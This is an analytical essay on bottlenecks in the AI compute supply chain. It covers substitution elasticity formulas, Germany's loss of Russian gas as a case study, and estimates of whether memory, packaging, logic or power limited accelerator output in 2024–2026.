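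output = min(what its workers can make, what its stocks of critical inputs allow, what customers order)

In May 2020, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* forecast that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% below its level in the last quarter of 2019. The official estimate, published later, was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast from banks and other institutions had been a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England had forecast 30%.

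Pichler and colleagues then reran the model with other assumptions to find out why it had worked. With the same closures but all inputs interchangeable, it predicted a fall in output close to the other institutions' 16.6%. With every input treated as critical, the predicted fall was about half. The ratings clearly mattered, but one accurate total is weak evidence that they were correct, because the fixed recipe combined with much milder closures also came within 4 to 6 percentage points of the actual fall. Forecasts for single industries were off by about 12 to 14 points on average. The selected version of the model predicted that car factories would work at 63% of their normal level, but the actual figure was a little above 20%. The researchers think this is partly because their model assumes that imports never run short. That assumption would make the model unusable for chips, which cross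 several borders before anyone uses them.

The model also shows that an industry's size is a poor guide to how much a disruption to it reduces total output. An 80% cut in the repair and installation of machinery, which accounts for less than half a per cent of the economy, reduced total output by about half within a month. The same cut to "other services", a category several times larger, reduced it by 6%.

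The survey's wording is worth copying for AI because it specifies a duration and excludes stockpiles. However, its categories are much too broad, grouping memory chips with televisions, and the ratings for all but two of the industries came from a single analyst. A useful version would have several engineers assess each grade of each material, and would repeat the question for durations of two weeks, six months and two years.

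Software can produce scores much faster. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from documents published by five companies. It scored each item by multiplying weights for its category, its date and its connection to past events, and then had the language model adjust the score for relevance. The risk rankings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of human experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is good enough for listing risks to investigate, but the method can't score a risk that none of the companies wrote about.

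### Hidden suppliers, wrong grades and easy entry

The most dangerous omissions from a supply chain map are usually several steps away from the buyer. Akimitsu cites research by the economists Baldwin and Freeman, who found that countries are more exposed to foreign shocks than the usual measures indicate, because links far up the chain are easy to miss. If three memory makers all buy one chemical from the same factory, a map that stops at the memory makers shows three alternatives but misses their single point of failure. ASML's monopoly, with its index of 10,000, depends on another monopoly, because the German company Zeiss makes all the mirrors in ASML's EUV machines.

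Market shares can also describe the wrong product. China makes 87% of the world's silicon metal, which Akimitsu lists among the inputs to chips, with an index of 7,590. But most silicon metal goes into aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels. Chip wafers need a far purer grade, whose leading makers include Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States. Market shares can also understate how much a factory depends on one supplier. A company with a small share of all sales of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, may be the only one whose EUV grade a particular factory has tested and approved. Approving another can take months, so shares of total sales value are a poor guide to which companies could replace it.

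Finally, a very concentrated market can still be fairly easy to enter. Gallium is not rare, though it has almost the highest index in Akimitsu's table. It occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and producers recover it while refining the ore into alumina. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina and throw away nearly all of the gallium. Akimitsu cites a 2016 assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as the world was producing. To collect it, a refinery has to add a recovery circuit to its existing plant, but it doesn't need a new mine.

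Firms in Australia, Canada, Greece and several other countries have announced gallium projects since China began licensing its exports of the metal in 2023. Two years later, China's share was still 99%. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, so investors have reason to fear that new producers will be undercut too. Losing Chinese gallium could therefore be serious in the first few months for anyone without stocks. After five years the loss should matter much less, provided that a government or a large buyer guarantees the new producers a price.

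## Measuring how easily an input can be replaced

A dependency map treats each input as either required (AND) or interchangeable with another (OR). Most real inputs lie in between, because users who lose part of their supply can make do with the rest, but less efficiently. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input's price rises 1% relative to other inputs and producers respond by using 0.5% less of it relative to those inputs, σ is 0.5. If they can't cut back on it relative to the others at all, σ is 0 and production requires inputs in fixed proportions.

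Economists call an input essential if output is zero without it. Whether an input is necessary depends instead on how large the loss would be and how long it would last. Users might be able to do without most of an essential input for years, as long as they kept a little of it.

### From a lost input to lost output

The standard model assumes that σ is the same however much of the input remains. Let s be the input's share of total cost before the loss and q the fraction of the input that is left. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output changes from Y0 to Y, where

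Y/Y0 = [s·q^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula divides by zero when σ is exactly 0 or 1, so those cases require limits. As σ approaches 0, Y/Y0 approaches q, so output falls in proportion to the input. As σ approaches 1, Y/Y0 approaches q^s.

If an input makes up 1% of costs and σ = 0.05, a 20% cut in its supply reduces output by 2.7%. The first exponent is −19, and 0.8^(−19) is about 69.4. The bracket is then 0.01 × 69.4 + 0.99, or 1.684. Raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, which is the new output as a fraction of the original. The table gives results for other cost shares, other values of σ and a much larger supply cut.

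| Cost share | 20% cut, σ = 0 | 20% cut, σ = 0.05 | 20% cut, σ = 0.5 | 90% cut, σ = 0.05 | 90% cut, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 87% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 89% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% | 11% | 90% | 82% |

Running costs are about a tenth of a data centre's total cost, while a chemical that a chip factory uses in small amounts might account for 1% or less of the factory's total cost.

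When σ is 0, losing a fifth of any input leaves a fifth of everything else idle, whatever the input's cost share. When σ is 0.05, losing a fifth of the cheapest input in the table reduces output by only about a seventh as much. But this protection almost disappears when the loss is large. With σ still at 0.05, losing 90% of that input reduces output by 87%.

Users can stretch the remaining supply of an input only so far. When σ is below 1, output per unit of the input can never rise by more than a factor of s^(−σ/(1−σ)), which is 1.27 for an input with a 1% share and σ = 0.05. A tenth of the usual supply of that input can therefore support at most 12.7% of the usual output. A 10% cut in supply reduces output by 0.3%, a 20% cut by 2.7%, a 30% cut by 11% and a 50% cut by 36%. Once the cut exceeds about a fifth, output falls nearly in proportion to the input. A moderate loss of a cheap input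 thus reduces output much less than the same loss of an expensive one, but a near-total loss is almost as damaging for either.

An input is essential in this formula if σ is 1 or less, because output then falls to zero as q does, however small the cost share. If σ is above 1, some output remains. With σ = 2 and a 1% share, losing the whole input reduces output by 2%. Whether AI research could continue at all without compute therefore depends on whether σ between compute and researchers is above 1. The distinction matters less for partial losses. With σ = 1 and a 1% share, losing 99% of the input reduces output by only 4.5%, even though the input is essential.

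The weakest assumption is that σ stays constant. Users first give up the uses they can most easily do without, as Olson found with ball bearings, so σ may fall as the shortage gets worse. Geerolf, in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, gives the example of the chemical industry, which can replace the natural gas it burns for heat but not the gas it turns into products. An estimate of σ from small price changes mostly reflects uses where the input is easy to replace, and may be much too high for a shortage that reaches the harder ones.

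### Germany without Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied natural gas. On 7 March, a group of economists forecast that losing all Russian gas would cut German output by 1 to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast a drop of 6 to 12%. The head of the chemical company BASF warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz said it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work.

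The pessimists feared that a gas shortage would reduce the supply of glass, then of bottles, then of medicine. If σ were zero at every step, a 20% loss of gas would eventually reduce all industrial output by 20%.

Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia stopped selling it. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline, to 40%, then to about 20%, and on 31 August to nothing. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, examined what happened next. Two of them had worked on the forecast of 1 to 3%, so they were judging their own prediction. They compared July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of 2019 to 2021:

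| Change in Germany's gas balance | % of earlier consumption |
|---|---|
| Russian gas lost | −41 |
| Extra gas from other countries | +33 |
| Lower consumption | +20 |
| Extra gas put into storage | −10 |

The estimates come from several sources and don't quite add up to zero. The loss is 41% instead of 55% partly because Russian deliveries had already fallen by early 2022, and partly because these nine months include the whole winter, when Germans burn the most gas.

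Norway supplied nearly half of the extra gas. Much of the rest arrived as LNG at Dutch, Belgian and French terminals and reached Germany by pipeline. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less. The economists had expected power stations to save 45%, but many French nuclear reactors were shut for repairs and a drought had reduced hydroelectric output, so the stations saved only 2%.

In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) looked at how German companies described their plans to investors between June and December 2022. Of 157 sentences about coping with the gas shortage, 30% concerned other kinds of energy, 25% lower consumption and 23% other suppliers. BASF told investors in April, four weeks after its chief executive's warning, that it could halve its gas use without disaster. It made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, at its main German site and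 more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was much cheaper.

The government also preserved the incentive to save gas. Suppose the price had risen from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour for a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The state would have taken €1,040 off its bill. Because this discount was based on past consumption, each kilowatt-hour saved would still have cut the bill by 25 cents. Other countries' policies resembled a price cap. Under a cap of 12 cents, each kilowatt-hour saved would have cut the bill by only 12 cents.

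Output in energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, glass and metals, fell by nearly 20%, but the cascade did not happen. The rest of German industry produced only slightly less, and the economy as a whole grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Engineers who said that their plants couldn't run on less gas were often right about those plants, but their customers could buy the same products from abroad. Moll and colleagues point out that this kind of substitution generally makes σ larger for a whole economy than for a single production process. Similarly, a finished accelerator design needs all of its memory stacks, but designers facing a memory shortage could shift production towards accelerators that carry less.

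The cut-off was a fairly mild test, because Germany lost all its Russian gas but only a fifth of its total gas consumption, and about half of that fifth went to fill storage. Even with σ as low as 0.05, the formula predicts only a small loss from a cut of that size. The episode is strong evidence that Germany could replace Russian gas, but we can infer little from it about what would have happened if Germany had lost most of its gas.

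### How much the shortage cost

In *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, Krebs (2023) compared Germany's output after the cut-off with a forecast that five German research institutes had made in the spring of 2022, because the economy might have grown without the cut-off. By that measure, Germany lost 4.3% of its output in the first year, more than the optimists had predicted and less than the pessimists had predicted. The average wage, adjusted for inflation, was 3.4% below the forecast. It fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950.

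The 4.3% probably overstates the effect of losing gas. The institutes had expected a strong recovery from the pandemic, and the difference between forecast and outcome includes the war's other effects, such as making businesses more cautious. But the original forecast of 1 to 3% left out the fall in production and employment that occurs when households pay more for energy and spend less on other things. Moll and colleagues call this probably the biggest gap in their earlier analysis.

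Moll and colleagues also disagree with Krebs about what the pessimistic forecasts described. Krebs argues that the forecast losses of 5 to 12% were for an actual shortage, which Germany avoided through government decisions and luck. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany would still have had gas in storage if Russian deliveries had stopped on 1 April. It would have received about 100 terawatt-hours less, but it finished the winter with 160 in storage, so 60 would have remained, about a quarter of capacity. Krebs expects that an April stop would have kept gas prices above €300 per megawatt-hour until winter. Both may be right, since a country can have enough gas and still pay a damagingly high price for it.

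Another dispute is over how much real substitution took place. An analysis by the research institutes, which Krebs cites, attributes only a third of industry's gas savings in 2022 to other fuels and greater efficiency, and two thirds to lower production. The ifo Institute's *Many Industrial Companies in Germany Cut Gas Consumption without Curbing Production* (2022) reports that 75% of the manufacturers that used gas in production said they had saved some without producing less. Both findings can be true because the 75% is a share of companies, while the one third is a share of the gas saved. Roughly 300 products account for about 90% of German industry's gas consumption. Most companies could easily save a little gas, while a few very large users cut production and left their customers to import the products.

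That last response works only if someone elsewhere can still make the product. BASF can make ammonia in America if Germany lacks gas, but no other country could supply nearly enough leading processors if TSMC stopped producing them. The German experience would therefore be a poor guide to the damage.

Geerolf had used the same formula to criticise the forecast of 1 to 3% before the result was known. For the 30% loss of gas that the forecasters assumed, the formula gives a fall in output of 2.3% with σ = 0.1, 11.3% with σ = 0.05 and 15.3% with σ = 0.04. A review of earlier studies found a median short-run σ for gas of 0.12 and an average of 0.18, which implies a 0.8% fall in output. But a quarter of the estimates were 0.05 or lower, which implies a fall of more than 11%.

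A forecaster who is unsure of σ should run the formula for each plausible value and average the resulting losses, rather than average the values of σ first. If σ is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.1, the average of the two losses is 8.8%, but putting the average σ of 0.07 into the formula gives a loss of 5.5%.

Geerolf's deeper objection is that the formula gets the mechanism wrong. With σ = 0.1, a 30% cut in gas supply multiplies the relative price of gas by 35 but reduces output by only 2.3%, which he finds hard to believe. He expected the heaviest users to shut down at such prices and stop using their other inputs too, rather than carry on with less gas. The fall in energy-intensive production fits his account, although the rest of industry kept going.

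### Why a small cost share can mislead

Krebs quotes a speech in which the economist Larry Summers imagined a country losing 80% of its electricity. Summers said some economists would explain that output couldn't fall by more than about 3%, because electricity was only 4% of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.05, the constant-elasticity formula gives a 76% fall in output.

The reasoning he was mocking is a misuse of Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten proved in 1978. In a competitive economy, and for a small shock to one industry,

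% change in total output ≈ (the industry's sales / GDP) × % change in its productivity

If electricity companies with sales equal to 4% of GDP became 1% less productive, total output would fall by about 0.04%. The theorem holds because buyers keep buying an input until the last unit is worth what it costs, so the price measures the value of a little more or less of it. Nothing else about the supply chain, including σ, affects the result. But if most of the supply disappears, buyers lose units that were worth far more to them than the price they paid.

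Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, use Walmart and the American electricity industry to illustrate the problem. Both had sales of about 4% of GDP, so a small shock to either would have the same effect on total output. After a large shock, shoppers could go to other stores, but most electricity users would have no alternative. Baqaee explains in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021) that the two industries' sales would show this difference, because Walmart's share of spending would fall while electricity's would rise sharply as users competed for the remaining supply.

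Baqaee and Farhi use this change to correct the theorem for large shocks:

log change in output ≈ ½ × (sales share before + sales share after) × log change in supply

They applied it to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and they estimated that oil production fell a cumulative 13% relative to its trend. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output. Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, more than two and a half times as much. The size of the fall in supply is debatable, but the ratio doesn't depend on it.

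The same correction provides a check on the German estimates. Spending on gas rose from about 1% of the country's total expenditure to about 4% at its peak, which implies a direct loss of about 0.6% with a 20% cut. Under the constant-elasticity formula, gas would have taken 41% of all spending if σ had been 0.05. A rise to 4% fits a σ of about 0.14, between the median and the average in the review that Geerolf used. This estimate is rough because long-term contracts shielded many users from the market price and gave them less reason to save gas.

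The correction is more useful for explaining a past shock than for predicting one, since nobody knows the later sales share in advance. A forecaster can still guess the share and check whether the guess is absurd. Rising spending on an input is little evidence that it is hard to replace unless the quantity bought is flat or falling. Spending on high-bandwidth memory has soared, but chip designers have been buying much more of it, so the increase alone doesn't show that they would pay almost anything to keep it.

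Both formulas also assume that prices reflect costs. Baqaee explains that when sellers charge large markups, an industry's sales no longer measure its contribution to output, and moving resources between firms can matter even after a small shock. Hornbeck and Rotemberg base their criticism of Fogel on the same point.

### Routes of adjustment and the time they take

A single value of σ does not distinguish between the different ways of coping with a shortage. Some restore part of the missing supply, which raises q, while others let users produce more with what they have, which raises σ. An analyst will usually learn more by listing them, with dates and quantities, than by borrowing an estimate of σ from another industry.

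- **Stocks** work immediately and then run out. They buy time for everything else on this list.
- **Other suppliers** can help within weeks if they have spare capacity and a grade that the user has already approved. Otherwise they need months or years.
- **Outbidding other users** is quick but moves the shortage to someone else. Europe attracted LNG by paying more than other buyers, and Asia's LNG imports fell from 1,640 to 1,330 terawatt-hours, although demand there may have been weak anyway. If only AI developers use an input, they can outbid only one another.
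- **Recycling** recovers part of what users have already bought, as when a factory captures its helium, but it first needs the equipment.
- **Redesign** removes the need for some of the input. Glassmakers can't convert a gas furnace to oil overnight, but given time some in Germany did.

Companies can also close or relocate instead of replacing the input. *Energy price shocks and short-time reactions of firms*, which draws on a survey of German companies, lists both responses alongside new machinery and changes of fuel. Closing and relocating reduce one country's need for the input, but closing does so by cutting output, and relocating helps only if the new site has its own supply. Neither should count as substitution when the shortage is worldwide.

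Most of these responses take time, so σ is higher when an interruption lasts longer. Economists call this the Le Chatelier principle. In their main model of ordinary business cycles, Baqaee and Farhi set σ between the materials and services that an industry buys at 0.001, following an earlier estimate. With that value, a 20% cut in an input with a 1% cost share reduces output by 19.6%, almost as much as a fixed recipe would. They also note that σ tends to be low between the products of different industries and high between firms in the same industry, such as rival memory makers.

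Suppose chip factories lose half their supply of a material that makes up 1% of their costs. They have enough in stock to fill the gap for two months. Other suppliers and recycling then raise the supply to 70% of normal, and later to 80%. In the second year, engineers find ways to use less of the material.

| Time since the loss | Supply, including stocks | σ | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 100% | 0.05 | 0% |
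| Months 3–6 | 70% | 0.05 | 11% |
| Months 7–12 | 80% | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| Second year | 80% | 0.1 | 0.7% |

Output over the first year is about 5% lower than normal, and most of the loss comes in the four months after the stocks run out. If the factories had held enough stock to fill the gap for six months, the loss would have been 1.4%. With no stocks, no other suppliers and no recycling, it would have been 36%.

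## Finding which input limits output now

The damage from losing some of an input depends partly on how much of it was spare, so a forecaster needs to know the binding constraint, the input that currently limits output.

### A worked example

Suppose an accelerator needs 2 logic dies (processors cut from a wafer) and 8 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In one year the world makes 10 million dies and 32 million stacks, so

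output = min(10/2, 32/8) = min(5, 4) = 4 million accelerators

Memory limits output, and 2 million dies are left over. Losing that many dies, a fifth of the supply, would not reduce accelerator output, but losing a fifth of the memory would cut it by 800,000. Raising the memory supply by 25%, to 40 million stacks, would raise output to 5 million accelerators and use all the dies. Beyond that, output would grow only if the supplies of both memory and dies increased.

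The value of one more unit of an input is its shadow price. Say that a finished accelerator is worth $20,000 more to its buyer than the cost of everything in it except dies and memory. If λD and λM are the shadow prices of a die and a stack, then

2λD + 8λM = $20,000

While only memory binds, an extra die is worth nothing, so λD is 0 and λM is $2,500. If memory makers charge only $500 a stack, a buyer gains $2,000 on each extra stack and will compete hard for it. Once both inputs bind, the equation no longer determines λD or λM. An extra stack by itself is worth nothing, but losing one costs $2,500, and losing a die costs $10,000. So when all of an industry's suppliers have expanded in step, the industry can be vulnerable to losing any input, even though more of any single input wouldn't help it.

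Nobody can look up a shadow price, but a scarce input usually leaves signs.

| Sign | Why it appears | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices far above cost | Buyers bid the price up towards the shadow price | Long contracts hold prices down, and better products cost more anyway |
| Long lead times | Orders arrive faster than factories can fill them | Worried buyers order twice and cancel later |
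| Full utilisation | The supplier has no spare capacity | Several suppliers can be busy while only one limits output |
| Prepayment | Extra capacity is worth more to buyers than it costs | A rich buyer may want to shut out its rivals |
| Rationing | The seller keeps its price below the shadow price and chooses among customers | The seller may have other reasons to favour some of them |

The newsletter article *Sold Out* (AI Central, 2026) describes two of these signs at the far end of the chain, where companies sell computing capacity. In March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply as much use of its Gemini models as Meta wanted to buy, and Meta told its staff to use AI sparingly. Google was itself renting 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $8,400 per chip. The costs given earlier for a one-gigawatt site come to about $1,400 per chip per month, if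 the owner spreads the building cost over five years. The comparison is rough, because SpaceX's price also has to cover interest and profit, and its chips may be better than average. Still, Google seems willing to pay several times what chips cost to get ones that are already running. We can't tell from the price whether the scarce part is the chip, the building or the power.

### From packaging to memory, 2024 to 2025

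To find out which input limited chip production, Epoch AI estimated the share of the world's supply of each input that went to the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). It estimated chip volumes from company revenues, calculated the wafers, memory and packaging those chips required, and divided each by total supply. It also adjusted for lead times, since factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about 8 weeks before.

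| Component | Share used by the four designers, 2025 | Share of component costs, early 2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | over 90% | 19% to 15% |
| HBM | over 90% | 52% to 63% |
| Advanced logic | about 12% | steady at 13–14% |

The shares matter because a company that can't get more of an input from its suppliers may still be able to take it from other customers. Doubling the four designers' supply of logic wafers would have required the makers of phones, PCs and other products to give up about 14% of theirs. Buying all the remaining HBM would have given the designers at most 11% more HBM. Logic therefore limited output less than HBM did, even though the logic factories were busy.

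However, a high share doesn't prove that an input is scarce. Chipmakers produce HBM and CoWoS packaging almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would use nearly all of both even in a glut. Changes over time are more informative. In late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's components explorer, the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then roughly doubled its capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. (That is lower than the figure in the table, which shows how uncertain these estimates are. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity.)

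Memory became harder to get as packaging became easier to get. The designers' share of HBM jumped in early 2025 and reached nearly 100% in the second half of the year. Part of that jump came from American export controls, which removed Chinese buyers from the market, and the rest came from new chips that carry far more memory. Removing Chinese buyers would, on its own, have eased the shortage for everyone else, so the rise in the share overstates how much tighter the market became.

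The prepayment offers are stronger evidence. Large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines in them. Epoch AI's cost figures, in the last column of the table, also support this. Memory's share of the cost grew while packaging's share fell, although some of that growth reflects the extra memory in each chip.

### The shortages of 2026

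By December 2026 the memory shortage was worse. SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year and its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). New memory factories take years to build, so most of that growth probably came from higher prices. Samsung's operating profit rose almost ninefold over the same year, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), and the company has already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory.

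The shortage has also spread beyond HBM. HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and manufacturers can switch production lines between HBM and conventional DRAM. Much of SK Hynix's growth came from conventional memory for servers. La Nación's *La producción mundial de chips de memoria para 2027 ya está vendida* (2026) reports that the chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, expects HBM and AI servers to use nearly 70% of the industry's DRAM capacity. That would leave about 30% for phones, PCs and everything else. Memory in 2026 is a little like logic in 2025, because AI companies can still get more of it by outbidding phone makers. But switching production lines takes time, and much less capacity is left to switch. Samsung also warns that the next generations of HBM will need larger dies with more layers, so each stack will use more of a factory's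 capacity.

The size of the HBM shortage is unclear. *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* (Maruccia) cites analysts who expect supply to cover about 60% of demand at the end of 2027, which would mean buyers want two thirds more than they can get. This may overstate the shortage, because buyers would want less at a higher price and tend to order more than they need when they expect a shortage.

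"Sold out" is just as vague. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that manufacturers had finished much of their bargaining over 2027 capacity, and CNews describes SK Hynix as practically sold out until 2029. Yet *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's long-term agreements cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung's cover 60–70%. The rest may be under shorter or looser arrangements, which buyers could drop more easily if their plans changed.

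Packaging is still tight. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes and its CoWoS packaging lines were all short of capacity in September, with Nvidia and Apple getting most of what there was. But customers now have an alternative in Intel's rival packaging process, EMIB-T, which Intel is preparing to expand for products due in 2027. *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* (Asianet Newsable) reports that when an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers whom Intel let down, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, hinted that it would. His answer suggests that TSMC expects to have some packaging capacity to spare.

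Logic is moving in the other direction. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use the 3-nanometre process, so Nvidia competes directly for TSMC's newer lines. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and other processors, made up 68% of TSMC's third-quarter revenue, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q3 Results)*. AI designers therefore have fewer customers left to outbid than in 2025. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October call with investors, reports that the company will build another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, but it won't start mass production until the first half of 2028. A second factory in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, but little relief can come before then.

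TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter, up from 59.5% a year earlier, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. That is a much smaller change than at the memory makers, which suggests that logic is less scarce than memory. But TSMC may be rationing its wafers instead of charging all that customers would pay, in which case its margin understates their shadow price.

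The evidence that substrates limit output is weak. A substrate is the small layered board that connects a packaged chip to the circuit board beneath it, and the best ones require an insulating film (ABF) and a stiff glass cloth (T-glass). *AI supply chain shortages shift from chips to equipment* (Wang, 2026) describes bottlenecks appearing in less visible parts of the chain. Other headlines in the same trade newspaper, DigiTimes, mention strained supplies of ABF substrates, a shortage of T-glass, and waits of more than 20 weeks for circuit boards. These suppliers are clearly busy, but long waits don't show that their products limit how many accelerators the world makes.

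Memory is most likely the component limiting accelerator output in December 2026, with 3-nanometre logic probably close behind. The gap between them determines how much extra memory would raise output. If there is enough logic for only 10% more accelerators, a 25% increase in memory will raise output by 10%, and the rest of the added memory will go into storage. Neither TSMC nor the memory makers publish the figures needed to measure this gap.

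### Getting power to the chips

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. By 2025 the largest training runs needed more than 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that power at the largest AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year, and the difference matches the roughly 40% annual gain in the energy efficiency of AI chips.

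For most sites, the difficulty is connecting to the grid. Before a new power plant or data centre can join, the grid operator has to study how it will change the flow of electricity and whether the lines need upgrading. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Most operators take applications in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind one that may never go ahead.

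Equipment is also slow to arrive. Electrical transformers, which change voltage for long-distance transmission or use in buildings, once took 24 to 30 months to deliver. *Power Is the First AI Policy* (New York University's DRI, 2026) puts the wait at up to four or five years. Orders and reservations for GE Vernova's gas turbines reached 100 gigawatts early in 2026, over three times the 30 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. However, most of the buyers may have nothing to do with AI.

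Operators will pay a lot to avoid these queues. At the costs given earlier for a one-gigawatt site, doubling running costs for a year would cost about as much as leaving the site idle for six weeks. An owner with chips waiting should therefore accept very expensive electricity if it arrives two months sooner.

Many companies have avoided the grid queue by generating their own power. xAI got a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days with gas turbines, and Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on turbines for its sites, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. But a gas-fired site has to wait for turbines instead, and usually for a pipeline. After state regulators blocked the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico, Oracle notified its partners that events outside its control might delay or end the project, according to The Week's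 *Data centers*.

Data centres could also draw more power from the existing grid, which has spare capacity except during rare peaks in demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down during those peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

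Developers can also split a training run between sites, so that no single place has to supply all the power. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI has also sketched a ten-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but it expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, because distant sites need very fast connections to exchange results. Splitting a run helps with local limits on power but doesn't reduce the total electricity needed.

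Electricity is essential, but an operator can replace any one source of it given enough time. Transformers and switchgear (the equipment that controls and disconnects circuits) are harder to replace, because grid power, gas turbines and solar farms all need them. China is the largest producer of both. A six-month interruption to gas turbines would delay the sites that had ordered them and push others back towards the grid. A two-year interruption to large transformers would probably delay most new sites, whatever their source of power, though existing sites would keep running until something broke.

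### Does power limit growth in the United States?

Anthropic argued in 2025 that electricity might limit output. It expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, after two decades in which electricity demand had barely grown. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company is short of power and of finished buildings to put chips in, according to the newsletter ruima. NYU DRI says that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation, and one Ohio utility has stopped connecting new data centres.

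Some of the more alarming figures overstate the shortage of power. Since 2000, American data centres' demand for power has grown by 19% a year and the grid by 2%, according to a study by the insurance broker Howden. TechRadar reports this as demand being ten times the supply, but the ratio is between growth rates. Data centres used 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% would take up another 1% of it in a year, about half of what the grid normally adds. The problem is that AI's demand has been growing much faster than 19%, and in only a few places.

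Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term, but electricity is only part of the reason. First-time developers are behind almost half of the American plans, and many of those plans would fail even with unlimited electricity. Local opposition, permits and a lack of builders also cause delays.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues instead that people overstate the power bottleneck. American generation has not grown for decades, but Ostrovsky argues that this is poor evidence of an inability to build, because demand had not grown either and real electricity prices stayed roughly flat. Ostrovsky adds that anyone who can afford the chips can probably also afford expensive power that can be built quickly.

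The price of memory, a component of AI accelerators, has soared, which suggests that chips still limited the industry as a whole in late 2026, while power limited particular companies and sites. If power were the only binding constraint, unused accelerators would pile up, their owners would stop ordering, and memory prices would fall. This evidence isn't conclusive, because buyers might be stockpiling chips for buildings that will open late. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, warns that some could end up with more chips than they have places to run them. In that case, component prices would fall only after the delays had become obvious.

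### What suppliers' statements are worth

Much of the public evidence on bottlenecks comes from people with something to sell. In October 2026 Elon Musk said that power and cooling held back AI more than chips did, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called power a major bottleneck. Shares in power companies rose. Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally* summarised their message as electricity, not chips, although Huang had called power only one of several bottlenecks and expected them to keep shifting. Musk also said that SpaceX could bring power online 12 to 18 months before its competitors by making turbine parts itself, so his claim of a shortage also promoted his company. Huang sells chips and has a commercial reason to reassure customers that chips aren't holding them back.

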